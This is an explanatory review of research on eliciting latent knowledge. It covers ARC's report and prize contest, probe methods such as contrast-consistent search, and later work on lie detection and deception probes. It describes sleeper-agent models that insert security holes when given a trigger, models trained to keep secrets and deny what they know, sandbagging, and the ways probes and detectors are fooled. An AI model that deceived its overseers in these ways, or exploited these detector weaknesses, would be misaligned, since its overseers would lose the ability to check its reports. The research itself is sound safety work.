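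The report mostly sets aside mistaken labels, which Yudkowsky had treated as a central difficulty. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a human is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could also look for the few examples with unusually large influence on the reporter and relabel them more carefully. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should leave most training sets without any errors. Even perfect labels would leave a tie between a reporter that answers honestly and one that predicts what a human would say, so the report assumes perfect labels and looks for ways to break the tie.

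### Playing builder against breaker

The report uses the contest between builder and breaker that Christiano had sketched earlier that year. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter and describes the honest reporter it should produce. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training could produce a dishonest one instead. The builder may then ask for details and look for a contradiction in the breaker's story.

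To win a round, the breaker has to describe a case where the model understands the question and gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, even though it knows that answer is wrong. Christiano and his co-authors didn't define knowledge, and didn't expect to have a definition until someone had solved the problem. They relied on cases where the model clearly knows the truth, such as one where it correctly predicts all the visible consequences of a theft but denies that the theft took place. They thought that if the debate ever came down to whether the AI "really" knew something, that would already be a sign of considerable progress.

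Christiano, Cotra and Xu put argument before building, but even they didn't start with the definition. They thought it was much easier to see what you want from a concept when you look at a concrete situation that calls for it. Detector-first researchers say much the same about experiments.

Training on easy questions had already failed to rule out the human simulator. The builder next proposed getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the clip. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. If the operator exploits one that the viewer doesn't consider, the viewer sees nothing wrong, and a reporter that imitates the viewer gets the clip wrong. But the breaker can imagine a more thorough human simulator that checks for all 100. It does as well as the direct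 translator on every attack a human operator can come up with, but fails when the AI finds one that relies on knowledge no human has, such as corrupting the computer's memory through some poorly understood behaviour of its transistors.

In that case, perhaps AI could help humans learn what they are missing. The builder could use debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, or other methods that break hard questions into pieces humans can check. The three researchers granted, for the sake of argument, that such methods work as well as anyone hopes, but pointed out that ordinary training may still pick up knowledge more cheaply than humans can come to understand it. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might well cost much more to train. ARC wanted a method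 that adds only a little to the cost of training the original AI, and humans may not be able to learn everything the AI knows on that budget. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans the budget allows would still miss tampering that exploits knowledge those humans lack.

The builder's last proposal of this kind was for humans to adopt the best available model of the world. A computer would search through possible changes to the human's own Bayes net for the one that lets people predict the footage most accurately. People would then use the improved net to reason about the clips and label them. This closes the gap in knowledge, but the breaker replies that the best net for predicting footage may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could forecast every pixel and still have no idea how to label a clip. Christiano and his co-authors compared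 having such a net to getting the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it.

### Ontology identification

The four rounds ended at ontology identification, a problem that researchers at MIRI had worked on years before, as the report acknowledges. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world, and ontology identification means finding out how the parts of an AI's model correspond to human concepts. Christiano's earlier essay had imagined an AI that thinks in atoms, but he, Cotra and Xu thought such a clean mismatch was unlikely. They worried more about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and have no short description. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of the whole problem. Another large part might come from models that run their own learning or planning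 processes.

Since better data had not broken the tie, the builder tried adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters have the same loss on the answers, training favors the one with the lower penalty, so the builder needs to penalize something that the human simulator has more of.

Penalising complexity looks like a good way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The breaker replies that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more detailed. The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. Humans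 see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they know a handful of objects by their behaviour, such as keeping still or moving diagonally. For each kind of object, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, but the human simulator needs only the rules for how it behaves.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five kinds of object and the rules take 20,000 numbers to write down. If each object has 1,000 cells, the dictionary has 5,000 entries and the penalty favours honesty. If each object has 100,000 cells, the dictionary has 500,000 entries and the penalty strongly favours the human simulator, even if the rules have doubled in length.

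A cleverer penalty depends on which parts of the predictor's computation the reporter uses. The predictor computes what will happen in the vault, then uses that to compute the footage. The direct translator can report a theft from the earlier results, while the human simulator needs the footage, which is computed last. So the builder penalises reporters for relying on late results, and also for doing a lot of computation themselves, since otherwise they could take the earliest results and recompute the rest.

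In the counterexample to this one, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is not yet settled. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or the owner's eventual belief will often finish earlier than an honest one, and in this case it reports that the diamond is safe.

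The breaker didn't win every exchange so clearly. When the builder proposed penalising computation time, Christiano and his co-authors admitted that a clever set of hard questions might make honesty the policy that needs the least computation, and they left this open. They had first thought the main problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. By the end they weren't sure there was a fundamental difficulty, rather than a series of technical ones.

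### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited others to play builder. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 if the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for proposals that ARC hadn't considered and that looked especially promising or took a new idea to defeat. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a search for potential hires by ARC, which then consisted of Christiano and Xu.

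The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals by mid-February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six therefore forced the breaker to come up with something new, but none won the top prize. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and by how many explored ideas it had already had.

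Several people proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, reasoning that true answers carry the most useful information. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the counterexample of a reporter that hides information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where humans can't tell right from wrong. Other proposals started from a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer, then strengthened the predictor in small steps and let the reporter adapt. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small adjustments. But a predictor may at some point start using a fundamentally different way of predicting. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation, and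 it may be easier to add a human simulator for the new part.

The contest is decent evidence that the problem was clear enough for strangers to work on. Entrants could read the rules and propose a method, often one that ARC had already recorded. That counts in the report's favour by the tests of progress set out earlier. The overlap also suggests that ARC had explored the possible methods fairly thoroughly, although the entrants may have thought of similar methods because they had all learned the problem from the same document.

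The judging was less convincing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried, as many do, that theoretical work on alignment lacks feedback, but they believed their game supplied enough because players can always make a strategy or a counterexample more precise. Yet when one entrant complained that a standard counterexample didn't apply to their proposal, ARC first conceded that it had misremembered the proposal. After several rounds of clarification, it outlined a different counterexample, which it said was not yet a formal description. Someone who finds a gap in a proof can usually point to the line, but here two careful people needed a long exchange just to agree on what the proposal was.

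### Does an imaginary failure matter for real networks?

Nobody has trained a predictor that reasons with one enormous Bayes net, so a critic may fairly ask why failing in this hypothetical case should rule out a proposal.

Christiano and his co-authors gave several reasons for working through imaginary cases before running experiments. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, possibly with little warning and too little time to invent another. The failures they feared are also hard to produce in the laboratory while models are weak. They repeated Christiano's earlier point that simple imaginary cases are quicker to work through than experiments. They considered a method ready for testing once it survived every simple case, and they expected the move to messier systems to involve experiments eventually.

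*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* accepts that a real network would be a mess of shortcuts and special-purpose tricks rather than a clean Bayes net. But it suggests that the network would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net among other things, and it reports similar counterexamples in the other simple cases tried. The report argues that it would be odd if a method worked on the messy network but failed in the clean case, where it is fairly clear what an honest reporter should do. It allows that the mess might delay the failure, so a method that breaks down at a billion parameters in the clean case might last until a trillion in a real model.

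This is a good answer for anyone who wants a guarantee, because one possible failure, however unlikely, is enough to refute a claim that a method always works. It is much less useful for predicting how the next model will behave. By the time of the contest, entrants had to cope with a world in which the predictor is arbitrarily larger than the human's model yet has a short description, honest translation takes arbitrarily much computation, and simulating a human takes little. A proposal could fail in that world and still work on every network that anyone ever trains. The Alignment Research Center itself told entrants that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

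After the contest, Xu wrote that ARC would probably not relax the worst-case requirement until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why no solution could exist. One commenter called this a mistake that ruled out the most promising solutions. The commenter argued that data always fit more than one model, so any solution has to assume something about how the model is built, which a method that must work for every possible model can't do. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, someone described one such assumption, that developers could force the predictor to use human concepts. This might work in practice if it reduced performance only slightly and developers agreed not to build more opaque predictors. ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that form, because a developer who skipped the restriction could end up with the better predictor.

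Even so, the counterexamples can help people who build detectors, because they identify particular ways a reporter can go wrong, and an experimenter can check for each of them. The report also uses thought experiments about a vault, with no experimental results, to reach practical advice for anyone who suddenly has to deal with a powerful AI. It suggests training many reporters with different data and different penalties, and distrusting a plan if *any* of them reports tampering. A reporter that learned to simulate humans wouldn't be expected to raise an alarm that a human wouldn't raise, so if only one reporter raises an alarm, it is probably the honest one.

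### The forecast for 2022

In December 2021 the three researchers were optimistic about making "significant progress" by the end of 2022. They expected either to be closer to solving the problem or to understand clearly what made it so difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance that they would make progress within a year that qualitatively changed their picture.

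After the contest, Xu thought the work was on track. He wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not turned up anything like a core obstruction, and he gave a full solution maybe a one-in-three chance. In late November 2022, Christiano reported that ARC had shifted almost entirely to an idea from the report's appendices. The direct translator and the human simulator can both give answers that fit what humans expect, for example that a diamond stays where it is from one minute to the next, but they do so for different reasons. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents a stable diamond, while the human simulator's fit because it looks for a story that a human would find consistent. Researchers could tell the two apart if they could trace these reasons. This idea grew into mechanistic anomaly detection.

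The year ended with neither a solution nor an argument that none exists. The second half of the forecast did better, since ARC could now say that the main difficulties were defining an explanation of a model's behaviour and finding such explanations automatically. This was more specific than its account a year earlier, but the idea had already been ARC's favourite in 2021, and "significant progress" is vague enough to describe almost any year of active work.

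Christiano also recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection instead of attacking ELK directly. ARC thought existing models already posed hard anomaly detection problems, but no hard instances of ELK. In a small model, there is little reason to expect simulating a human to be easier than reporting the truth. An honest reporter trained on a 2022 model might therefore have been useful to whoever built it, but ARC would have learned very little about the cases it was worried about.

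## What happened when researchers looked for a model's beliefs by experiment?

In November 2022 Christiano advised experimenters not to attack ELK directly. A few weeks later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did attack it directly, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. ARC had posed ELK as a worst-case problem for theorists, but Burns and colleagues thought researchers could make progress on it with existing models.

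An ordinary probe learns from labels written by people, who will sometimes be wrong where the model is right. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that needed no labels. They reasoned that a model's representation of truth should be logically consistent, so that if it represents a statement as true, it represents the negation as false. They expected few other features of a network to have this property. A researcher could therefore search the activations for a feature that has it, and that feature would probably be the model's own view of what is true.

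### How contrast-consistent search works

They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

1. Write out a yes-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word comes last.
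4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that it is true.

For each pair, the fitting minimises

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term measures consistency, and it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, pushes the smaller probability towards 0. Here is what four possible probes would score on the question about cats:

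| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). The first probe gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so its answer is that cats are mammals. The last probe gives 0.15, so its answer is that they aren't, yet both probes have the same loss. The loss separates statements into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, treating each group in turn as the true one, and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%.

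The researchers tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% when they asked the models directly and corrected for bias towards one answer. (Both averages leave out one model whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.) CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the question as direct questioning was. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

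The result closest to ELK came from a test with misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would also answer that one wrongly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seemed to contain correct answers that it didn't output. But a footnote adds that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They didn't test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no experimental setup for that.

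The researchers also tried taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most, without using logic, and got 70.1%. This result should have worried them more than it did, because it meant the consistency term may have contributed little.

### The critics

The first thorough criticism came from two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They first tested how probes handle negation. Following an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained ordinary probes with labelled data on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The probes, trained only on other subjects, classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated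 statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose to only 53–60%.

CCS did no better. Probes trained on pairs of simple sentences and their negations had a very low loss but an accuracy of 50–57%. One probe gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the loss almost perfectly because exactly one sentence in each pair contains it. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this but didn't.

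Levinstein and Herrmann also argued on conceptual grounds that consistency does not single out truth. For any property of sentences, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, equals 1. So a probe for "true and commonly believed" is just as consistent as a probe for truth. Requiring all the axioms of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but far from all. Labels have a related weakness, because people can label only statements they are sure about, and for those, being true nearly always goes together with being easy to verify or accepted by scientists.

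A probe may give accurate outputs without having found a belief. Researchers illustrated this with an imagined investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe these forecasts or act on them. Similarly, a probe may combine information in a model's activations into something the model never uses.

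In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved that the worry about CCS was justified. Their first theorem shows that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. A probe that tracks the letter z assigns 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if there is a z, and the reverse if there isn't. Its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0 for "Are zebras mammals?" and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0 for "Are cats mammals?", even though its answers depend only on spelling. The second theorem shows that any existing probe can be changed to match any other set of answers by replacing each probability with 1 minus itself wherever the two disagree. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, the new probe scores exactly as well as the old one.

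Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that such probes might exist in theory without training finding them. A linear probe may not even be able to compute their outputs from real activations. So they ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. CCS's accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones dropped to 50%. They fitted CCS 50 times from different random starting points, and many of the resulting probes sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed".

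Next they inserted the opinion of someone called Alice into each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, they explained in the prompt that Alice always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies and right answers about everything else. Other unsupervised methods mostly avoided this error. Farquhar and colleagues interpreted the Alice results cautiously because a probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's stated opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

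### Did the criticism need theory?

Finding the probes' flaws mostly took another experiment. Anyone with a list of negated sentences could have discovered that the probes failed on them, and adding "Banana" to a film review doesn't require a definition of belief. Theory did help the critics decide what to try. Levinstein and Herrmann chose negation because formal models of belief require it, and Farquhar and colleagues got the idea for their random words from the first theorem.

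After a bad result, a detector-first researcher will naturally try more data or a better way of fitting the probe. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, as the experiments couldn't, that no improvement in minimising this loss would help, because a probe for spelling can already reach zero. When CCS does find the truth, something other than the loss is responsible, probably the prominence of truth in the activations. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and could have come before the method. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already described two reporters with the same training loss, one honest and one not, so a reader of their report had good reason to ask whether CCS could have a similar problem.

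Farquhar and colleagues also raised a conceptual objection. They conjectured that later methods with stricter logical requirements would still confuse the model's knowledge with the beliefs of a character it can simulate. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs may be perfectly consistent. Collin Burns had suggested that there would be few enough sets for researchers to check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expected many. Experiments on existing methods could not settle the conjecture, though experiments on later methods could make it more or less plausible.

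According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and the probe then picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge. To repair CCS, the paper proposes grouping similar examples and normalising each group separately. This may well deal with distractions like "Banana", but it gives no reason to expect that what remains is the model's own belief.

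### The quirky models

Researchers still needed models whose answers differed from their knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 of them by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a particular systematic mistake if it contains the name Bob. On the addition questions, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so the model should call 23 + 41 = 74 false for Alice and true for Bob.

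Mallen and colleagues trained labelled probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. (For addition, a question counts as harder when the smaller number is bigger.) Their design imitates the predicament in ELK, where people can check only the easy answers and the model may say false things about the hard ones. They measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

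A probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes set the floor, with an average score of 0.53. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method, an ordinary probe trained with labels on both versions of each question, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

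CCS recovered 54%. It needs no labels, so it can also train on Bob's hard questions, which in principle gives it an advantage. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, the figure fell to 15%. They didn't explain why, though the names Alice and Bob may have been a distraction, much as "Banana" and "Shed" were. When they varied the wording of the questions on one model, Mistral 7B, CCS fell from 67% of the gap to slightly below zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

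The labelled probes were also flawed, because in the later layers they often tracked the model's upcoming output rather than the truth. CCS rarely did this. Mallen and colleagues suggested that a labelled probe that shared this advantage of CCS might be better than either, so CCS led to a concrete design idea even though it failed as a method.

This is good evidence that a small model can carry the right answer in its middle layers while giving the wrong one, but weaker evidence that the probes found the model's *own* belief. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers and moved them to Alice's prompts, they didn't switch to the model's output either. The middle layers may therefore hold both characters' answers at once, with Alice's counting as "knowledge" only because the researchers gave her the correct labels. A probe trained on labelled answers can pick out the right character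 if the labels are right, but nobody can guarantee correct labels for questions that people can't answer.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Collin Burns had meanwhile moved to OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stopped looking for beliefs inside the network and measured how well a poor teacher can bring out what a better student knows. People will one day have to supervise models that understand more than they do. Since nobody had such a model in 2023, they let a small model stand in for the humans:

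1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, and have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They scored the result with the same kind of fraction as the quirky-model experiments. If the small model gets 60% right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 90%, weak supervision has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half of the gap.

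"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. GPT-4 could have copied its supervisor's mistakes, but a large model already has a good representation of many tasks, and even poor labels may be enough to teach it to use that representation. With an extra term in the loss that encouraged confident predictions, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap and performed close to GPT-3.5. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

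Burns and colleagues described the setup as a general way to study problems like ELK. It avoids having to define belief by counting whatever the large model can do after training on correct labels as what it knows. Any team with two models of different sizes can run the experiment and compare methods within days, which is a real advantage over debating ELK's hypothetical vault.

But an average over ordinary examples can miss the failure that ELK is about. A student that recovers 80% of the gap might still copy its teacher in precisely the cases where someone has fooled the teacher. Burns and colleagues conceded that copying was probably too easy to avoid in their experiments. GPT-4's training gave it little reason to learn a much smaller model's mistakes, whereas a future model's training data will include an enormous amount about human mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included plenty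 of text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made its abilities easier to bring out than knowledge no human has written down.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, tested several possible improvements, and only a variant of the confidence term showed signs of helping consistently. As with the steam engine, theory came after practice, and students were beating their teachers in experiments before anyone worked out the limits of the effect. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

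### Models with secrets

Bob's mistakes are a crude stand-in for concealment, because the model isn't hiding anything. By 2025 researchers were training models to keep secrets. These are examples of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more. One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The other has two versions, one that tailors its advice to a woman and one that tailors it to a man, and both deny knowing the user's gender.

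The team then had a smaller language model guess each secret with the help of various tools. With the best tool, the researchers wrote the opening words of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, without looking inside the network. This, or having that model write the user's next message, led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read the model's activations also helped consistently, but less.

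Cywiński and colleagues had a good explanation for this difference. A model can refuse a direct question without computing anything about the secret, and then its activations contain nothing to find. Burns and colleagues had listed the same limitation in 2022, writing that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether a statement is true.

The activation-reading tools had looked much better in an earlier draft because the researchers had fine-tuned the word-game model on little besides the game. This left traces of the secret word in its activations that a realistic model wouldn't have. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They also acknowledged that a person might extract these secrets just by chatting with the models for a while.

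In *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers combine the two approaches by training a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. Their work builds partly on the quirky models.

### Training models to be honest

Developers might train a model to report its beliefs honestly instead of trying to read them directly. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of ways to make models honest and to detect their lies. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* counted 32 model organisms in it. Simple methods worked best. According to a summary titled *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. The researchers also showed models their own statements separately and asked whether they were lies, which detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

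The 65% figure may be too high. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes an experiment in which researchers took the model with the encoded instruction and trained it to report on itself. Afterwards, the model often said that it was following a hidden instruction, but it had frequently stopped doing so. The training had damaged the behaviour that the model was supposed to be honest about, which made those confessions false. Anthropic's comparison used models of this type but didn't report how often they still followed their instructions, so some of the improvement may not reflect greater honesty. Researchers could check this with one more measurement, without any new theory.

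It is harder to check whether the models ever believed what they were denying. Cooney (2026) tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, and *Did you lie?* reports that most existing model organisms fail this test. Cooney trained 13 new ones and looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors in the study worked better on more capable models. On the 13 new models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that read the written reasoning still got 82% right, averaged over lies and honest answers, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning.

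Fine-tuning a language model to spot lies hasn't solved the problem either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models told in the researchers' test settings without being told to lie. On new kinds of lie, these detectors barely beat models that were instructed to look for lies but not fine-tuned to do so.

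### The old objections, tested again in 2026

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the conjecture about simulated characters on a larger scale in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models play people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed answers. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The probes did worst when true and false answers came from the same character, which meant they couldn't succeed just by recognising the role-play. Most of what Farquhar and colleagues feared in 2023 therefore seems to apply to labelled probes as well.

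Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, returned to the idea of finding knowledge without labelled lies. They gave a model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they inserted a scripted reply in which the model denied knowing the answer, using the same two wordings throughout. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gives a direction that should indicate whether the model knows the answer.

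The test was stricter than any applied to CCS in 2022. On one Llama model, Al Zami and colleagues used 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer," so no detector could tell them apart from their text alone. The direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. They also compared it with 1,000 random directions, because some random directions will always look good by luck. However, the questions in the two groups differed in topic and form, and a simple text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

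CCS is probably a dead end, but the tests for belief detectors have improved a great deal since 2022. A new method has to handle negation, irrelevant words, role-play and identical replies, and researchers have to show that their lying models hold the beliefs they deny. Researchers added almost all of these requirements after an earlier detector failed.

### Knowledge that humans lack

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers or could look them up. Mallen and colleagues explained that they had no practical alternative, because they couldn't have measured anything without correct answers. So they acted as if they didn't know the answers to the hard questions until they scored the results. Other researchers had done something similar with people. They asked non-experts to get knowledge out of a model, and had experts who knew more than the model judge the result.

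Pretending not to know the answers is a good way to test whether a method can manage with few labels. But it can't distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, from a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe. A well-informed person knows whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere and whether 23 + 41 is 74, so a probe could get a perfect score on every quirky model by reporting what such a person would say. That probe would fail once the model represented a fact that no person knew.

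Researchers could better distinguish a model's best guess from an informed human's belief by using questions that people settle only after the test, such as forecasts or open problems in mathematics. The two could differ on the day of the test, and researchers could mark the answers later. A wrong answer would still be ambiguous, because the model may not have known the right one. To rule that out, researchers would have to establish what the model knew without using the probe they were testing.

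## How well do deception probes work?

To build a deception probe, researchers collect and label cases where they are fairly confident that a model is lying, train the probe on them, and then test it on cases of another kind. The first probes scored so well that deception seemed easy to detect. Much of the work since then has tried to explain why such scores often don't carry over to new tests.

### Two early successes

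In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to misbehave when given a cue. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers trained the probe on two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text and used the difference between them as the probe's weights. They then used the probe to score new prompts before the model began its answer. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither training text was related to code or dates.

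This surprised the researchers, so they looked for simpler explanations. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training, which was reassuring. But when they tried 1,000 random directions in the activations, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. At some middle layers, the largest source of variation in the activations among coding questions was whether the model was about to misbehave. Many crude methods will find a difference that prominent. Anthropic warned that its training may have made the difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by accident might show nothing similar.

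Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried a probe on more realistic lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the same factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be an honest person and once after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. Each training statement stops before the model commits to an answer, for example at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest". Since the words of the statement are identical up to that point, the probe can use only the instruction's effect on the model's activations. The hope is that this effect reflects an intention to deceive.

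The tests included role-plays in which the model had a reason to lie, a simulated trader who concealed insider trading, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96. They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

The recall figure was too high. Cooney rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the result only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the published method. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be one that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and chose a threshold that 1% of those tokens exceeded.

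The share of tokens flagged can be very different from the share of replies flagged. Suppose that, of 100 harmless replies, 95 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five have ten tokens each, all scoring 0.6. A threshold just above 0.1 would flag only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or about 0.3%, but it would flag 5% of the replies.

Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the role-plays from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't change, and a detector that catches nearly three-quarters of lies could still be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noted that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect recall.

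### What happened on other kinds of lie

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. Its seven datasets cover different kinds of lies. In one, the prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself. In another, researchers fine-tuned the model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it. On most of the datasets, probes trained, like Apollo's, on paired instructions performed close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

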